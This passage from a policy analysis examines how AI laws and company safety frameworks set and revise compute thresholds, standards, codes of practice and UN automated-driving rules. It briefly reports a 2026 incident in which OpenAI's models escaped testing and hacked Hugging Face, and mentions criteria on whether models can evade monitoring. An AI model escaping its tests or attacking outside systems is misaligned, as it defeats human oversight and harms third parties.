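after *t* years. Suppose *g* is 3. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. Cutting the threshold to 10²⁵ would keep such models covered for only about 25 months from the signing of the law. If *g* is 6, it would do so for about 15 months. California's procedure, which takes at least a year, could barely keep up.

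Whether the threshold should fall depends on which models legislators want to cover. If they want to cover every model that can do a certain kind of damage, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If they want to cover only the few most advanced models at any time, it may have to rise, because ordinary developers will eventually be able to afford 10²⁵ operations. Neither law states clearly which of these aims its threshold is meant to serve.

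Anthropic called the training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. The lower threshold would also impose on competitors duties that Anthropic already largely meets by choice.

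David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objected on 30 November that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller developers and favour richer ones. He argued, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, that the threshold is about a hundred times below the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. Kaplan's figures, published four days later, weaken that comparison because the gap is less than tenfold for most of the year's Claude models. The concern about small developers is reasonable, but legislators can address it by exempting companies below a certain size.

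#### The Hugging Face incident

SB 53 also didn't cover a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks it was a mistake to make the second one narrower, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

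McCandlish blames the gap on the reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold. But lowering the threshold might not have been enough, because under SB 53 a loss of control generally counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Legislators would probably need to change both the threshold and the definition of a critical incident to cover a similar hack.

### Other ways to decide which models are covered

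SB 1047 would have combined a computation threshold with a cost threshold, covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Authorities can check cost in a company's accounts, but a cost threshold goes out of date even faster than a computation threshold because computing also gets cheaper. If each year efficiency triples and the same money buys 1.4 times as many operations, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $24 million to reproduce after one year and less than $6 million after two.

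Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and a lower loss means better predictions. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use it to set common limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that pretraining loss does not reflect later training. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149.

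Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was. They still think a limit on loss would be better than none.

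| Basis for the threshold | When the developer knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training | Better methods put capable models below it |
| Training cost | Before training | The same, and cheaper computing adds to the problem |
| Developer's revenue | Once a year | Misses small companies with capable models |
| Pretraining loss | During training | Ignores later training and is open to manipulation |
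| Tested capability | After training | Tests are imprecise and need frequent replacement |

A test of company size is the easiest to check and changes slowly. SB 53's revenue test applies only to developers that have also trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A test based on revenue alone would miss a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which by 2025 had raised billions of dollars without selling a product. A test based on research spending would cover it.

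Thresholds based on capability are the closest to what legislators care about. Anthropic proposes looking at what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributed to developing the next system. Its proposal includes independent evaluators inside the company. But a developer would not know its legal duties until it had trained and tested the model, and those duties could depend on how hard the testers tried.

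These measures work better together. A fairly low compute threshold could determine who has to test a model, and the test results could determine what else the developer has to do. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would then have to do little more than test it. The EU comes closest to this because it can designate a model based on its capabilities, but it relies on the Commission or its scientific panel to notice models below the threshold. Authorities can't rely on public estimates to find models near the threshold, because developers usually keep their training computation secret and outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's.

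### When a changed number reaches existing models

If California lowered its threshold to 10²⁵, a developer's safety framework would have to cover models it had already released, but the developer would not need to write transparency reports for them. Some developers would become subject to the law for the first time.

Other states would have to decide separately. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier model laws, which American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. A model could therefore be subject to stricter duties in one state than in another.

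The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets the threshold. The Act has no transitional provision for a model that meets the threshold only because the Commission lowered it. Unless the Commission sets a later date in the delegated act that lowers the threshold, developers could have two weeks to prepare for duties they had no reason to expect.

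A similar gap affects the list of high-risk uses, which the Commission can also extend by delegated act. Suppose that in 2030 it adds software for screening tenants. A vendor that first sold such a tool in November 2027 would seem to keep the exemption for existing systems, because Article 111 refers to the date the high-risk duties began. A vendor that started in January 2028 would not, although neither could have known that the use would become high-risk. The Commission could avoid this by setting a separate cut-off date each time it extends the list.

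Legislators gave the Commission further tasks of this kind in 2026. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where another product law already provides equal protection, so that manufacturers don't have to meet the same requirement twice. It must also write AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The European Union explains in the recitals that machine makers may follow the AI Act's standards until standards for those requirements exist. This is a useful model for other transitions because it lets manufacturers start work before the specialised standards are ready.

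### Standards that change by reference

A law that cites a technical standard can use a dated or an undated reference. A dated reference names one edition, such as the 2027 version of a test for bias. Later editions have no legal effect until someone updates the law, so the reference goes out of date. With an undated reference, each new edition applies automatically, which lets the organization that writes the standard change what the law requires.

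When American agencies incorporate a private standard into a regulation, they normally have to cite a dated edition, and only the edition they approved counts. Under an older exception in drug law, a medicine sold under a name in the *United States Pharmacopeia*, a collection of quality standards published by a private non-profit body, generally has to meet that book's standard for strength and purity or have the difference stated on its label. The publisher revises the standards continually without a vote in Congress, and companies normally get about six months' notice.

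The EU cites specific editions of standards and allows a transition between them. After the standards bodies revise a harmonised standard, the Commission decides whether to cite the new edition in the EU's official journal. It also sets a date on which the old edition stops giving a presumption of compliance. For example, in May 2024 the Commission cited a new edition of the standard on safety controls for machines and let the old edition keep its effect until May 2027.

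Suppose the Commission cites a new edition of the bias test in March 2030 and keeps the old one valid until September 2031. A hiring-tool vendor can use either edition during those eighteen months. Afterwards it can still sell a tool tested under the old edition, because standards are voluntary, but it has to prove compliance another way. Copies it supplied earlier don't become unlawful. If the Commission allowed no overlap, the vendor would lose its presumption of conformity as soon as the new edition was cited, even though neither the law nor the tool had changed.

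Critics object that standards bodies make decisions that belong to elected legislators. A standard for hiring tools might set how large a difference in error rates between men and women is acceptable, a question of fairness as much as engineering. Companies can afford to send engineers to the committees, but most groups representing job applicants can't. The public often has to pay to read the finished standard, although the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in free access to the harmonised standards at issue.

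Dated references partly answer the objection, because a public body must approve each edition. National governments and the European Parliament can also formally object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its legal effect. But officials reviewing hundreds of pages of technical text may miss a choice about fairness that the committee did not point out. Legislators could set fairness limits in the law and leave only the measurement method to the standard.

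### Codes of practice after the 2026 amendments

Codes of practice are quicker to write than standards. Independent experts drafted the EU's code for general-purpose models, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it in 2025, while Meta refused.

Originally, the Commission could approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU by adopting an implementing act, which goes through a committee of national governments. The 2026 amendment removed this step, so the Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment. The EU's stated reason is that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity.

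A developer may still rely on an adequate code to show compliance until a harmonised standard replaces the code. A company that does not sign the code must show compliance by other means.

The amendment makes codes easier to revise because a new version no longer needs a committee vote, but it also removes governments' formal opportunity to reject one. This seems acceptable while codes remain voluntary and carry little legal weight. But if authorities in practice treat the code as the measure of good conduct, the people who write it will have much the same influence as a standards body, with fewer formal checks. If the Commission finds the separate code on marking AI-generated content inadequate, it can write binding common rules, and governments still vote on those.

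### Broad duties in UN Regulation No. 185

Another way to avoid revising technical details is to leave many of them out. The UN forum did this in Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, which it approved in June 2026. The regulation covers vehicles that perform the whole task of driving, including cars, buses and lorries. It relies less on fixed tests with pass marks than on three kinds of evidence, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026):

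- a safety management system, meaning the manufacturer's procedures for keeping the vehicle safe throughout its life, which auditors examine
- a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use
- monitoring and reporting of how the vehicles perform on the road

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* explains that the manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer can use simulations, test tracks and public roads to do this, but must also show that the simulations are credible.

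The earlier regulation on automated lane keeping needed a new series of amendments to raise its speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h. Under No. 185, a manufacturer that wants its system to drive faster can extend its safety case and ask the authority to accept it, so the forum does not have to vote on each new speed, road type or sensor. But the forum first had to adapt about 90 existing regulations, because many of them were written for vehicles with a driver and driver's controls.

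#### What assessors must do

Safety cases reduce the work of revising the rules but give approval authorities more to do. In a fixed test, an engineer measures whether the car stops in time, but to assess a safety case, the authority has to judge whether the manufacturer has considered the right dangers and whether a million simulated kilometres are good evidence of how the car will behave on a real wet street. That takes specialists in software and statistics, whom manufacturers also want to hire.

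Authorities may also reach different conclusions on similar evidence. Because countries recognise each other's approvals, a manufacturer could apply to the country it expects to be most lenient. To reduce these differences, the forum is preparing a guidance and interpretation document. If that document becomes detailed enough to decide most cases, it will bring back some of the fixed rules in a form that is easier to change but harder for outsiders to follow. China is basing its national rules on the parallel global text but adding more detailed requirements, which suggests it doesn't think broad duties are enough.

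Even a broad rule needs definitions. In May 2026 an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the question to a later meeting. A month before the vote, the experts also discovered that the draft left out changes they had already agreed on.

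Broad duties also make it impossible for a manufacturer to tell in advance how long the safety case for an existing product will be good enough. A numbered series of amendments shows which requirements a car met and when they changed. Under a broad duty, what counts as an "unreasonable" risk can become stricter as the technology improves, without any new number or transition date. A system that an authority accepts in 2027 might not pass in 2032 under the same text. Monitoring gives authorities evidence about cars already on the road and a reason to act if they perform badly, but it doesn't remove this uncertainty for manufacturers.

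#### Where adoption stands

The regulation is not yet law. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the members of the 1958 Agreement object within six months. If they don't, it should enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to enter into force about a month after the vote. Canada, China and the United States took part in the work but are not members of the Agreement, so the parallel global text matters more for them.

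### Versions of company safety frameworks

AI developers also write rules for themselves, called safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes these as guidelines for anticipating and managing the risks of advanced models. In a framework, a developer specifies in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous without adequate safeguards, such as the ability to help someone with basic training build a biological weapon. The developer then tests its models for those capabilities.

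Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each has since revised its framework, making some parts stricter and others looser:

| Company and date | Tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Linked each dangerous capability to specific safeguards | Allowed six months instead of three between full rounds of testing |
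| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended a security level for each dangerous capability | Said its adoption of the measures might depend on other developers |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Required a report on whether safeguards are sufficient | Removed persuasion from the tracked risks; allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | None | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to withstand |
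| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation; extended safety reviews to some internal uses | None announced |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Promised regular public risk reports | Dropped its promise to stop training if safeguards were not ready |

Several of the looser rules are a response to competition. If one developer stops and the others continue, the world may be no safer and the cautious company loses influence. OpenAI limited its exception by promising to publicly announce any use of it and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. But if every developer is allowed to relax its rules because another has, the least careful company can lead all of them to weaken their rules.

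In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The narrower standard may have been realistic, since few companies can stop a skilled spy on their own staff. But if a company can change a requirement just before having to meet it, outsiders can't rely on the requirement. Anthropic can also do more than its framework requires. In November 2026 it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei (2026) describes as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

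#### Recording changes

Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its safety framework online and lists the main differences. OpenAI included a list of changes with its April 2025 version, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that it omitted one of the more important changes. The first version had promised to test models that OpenAI had specially retrained to bring out dangerous abilities, while the second required such tests only in some cases.

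The EU's code of practice asks signatories to give each update a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The UN numbers its vehicle regulations in a similar way, but under the code each company decides what to list.

#### Models already released

The frameworks mostly apply when a developer trains, releases or significantly changes a model. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, it kept Claude Sonnet 4 and its older models under the previous protections because it had not found the same level of risk in them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers an existing model if the company changes how people can use it, such as by releasing its weights. If nothing changes, the company does not have to repeat the tests.

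This saves work on models that are clearly weaker than the newest one, but better tests, or better tools connected to the model, may later reveal abilities that the developer missed. If that happened, Anthropic's 2024 version required the company to restrict the model or replace it with a less capable one if it could not quickly add safeguards. Those steps are practical only for a hosted model.

#### California's duty to justify changes

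Until 2026, American law did not require developers to have a safety framework or to follow it. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) now requires large developers to do both, and to publish any materially changed version, with their reasons, within thirty days. Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million.

SB 53's duty to comply has already led to a complaint. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing its latest models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control over its models. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. Before SB 53, a company that broke such a promise risked mainly bad publicity.

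But the law gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that misses a commitment may have to pay a fine, while one that deletes the commitment beforehand only has to explain why. No authority has to approve the change or judge the explanation. Companies also have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since a vague framework is harder to breach than a precise one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices matter elsewhere. Other governments may therefore copy this weakness.

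Legislators could set different rules for tightening and loosening a safety framework, much as drug regulators let companies add a stronger warning immediately but review other changes first. A developer could tighten its framework at any time and explain afterwards. To loosen it, the developer would have to publish the new text and its reasons thirty days before the change took effect, and could not apply the looser version to a model it planned to release during those thirty days.
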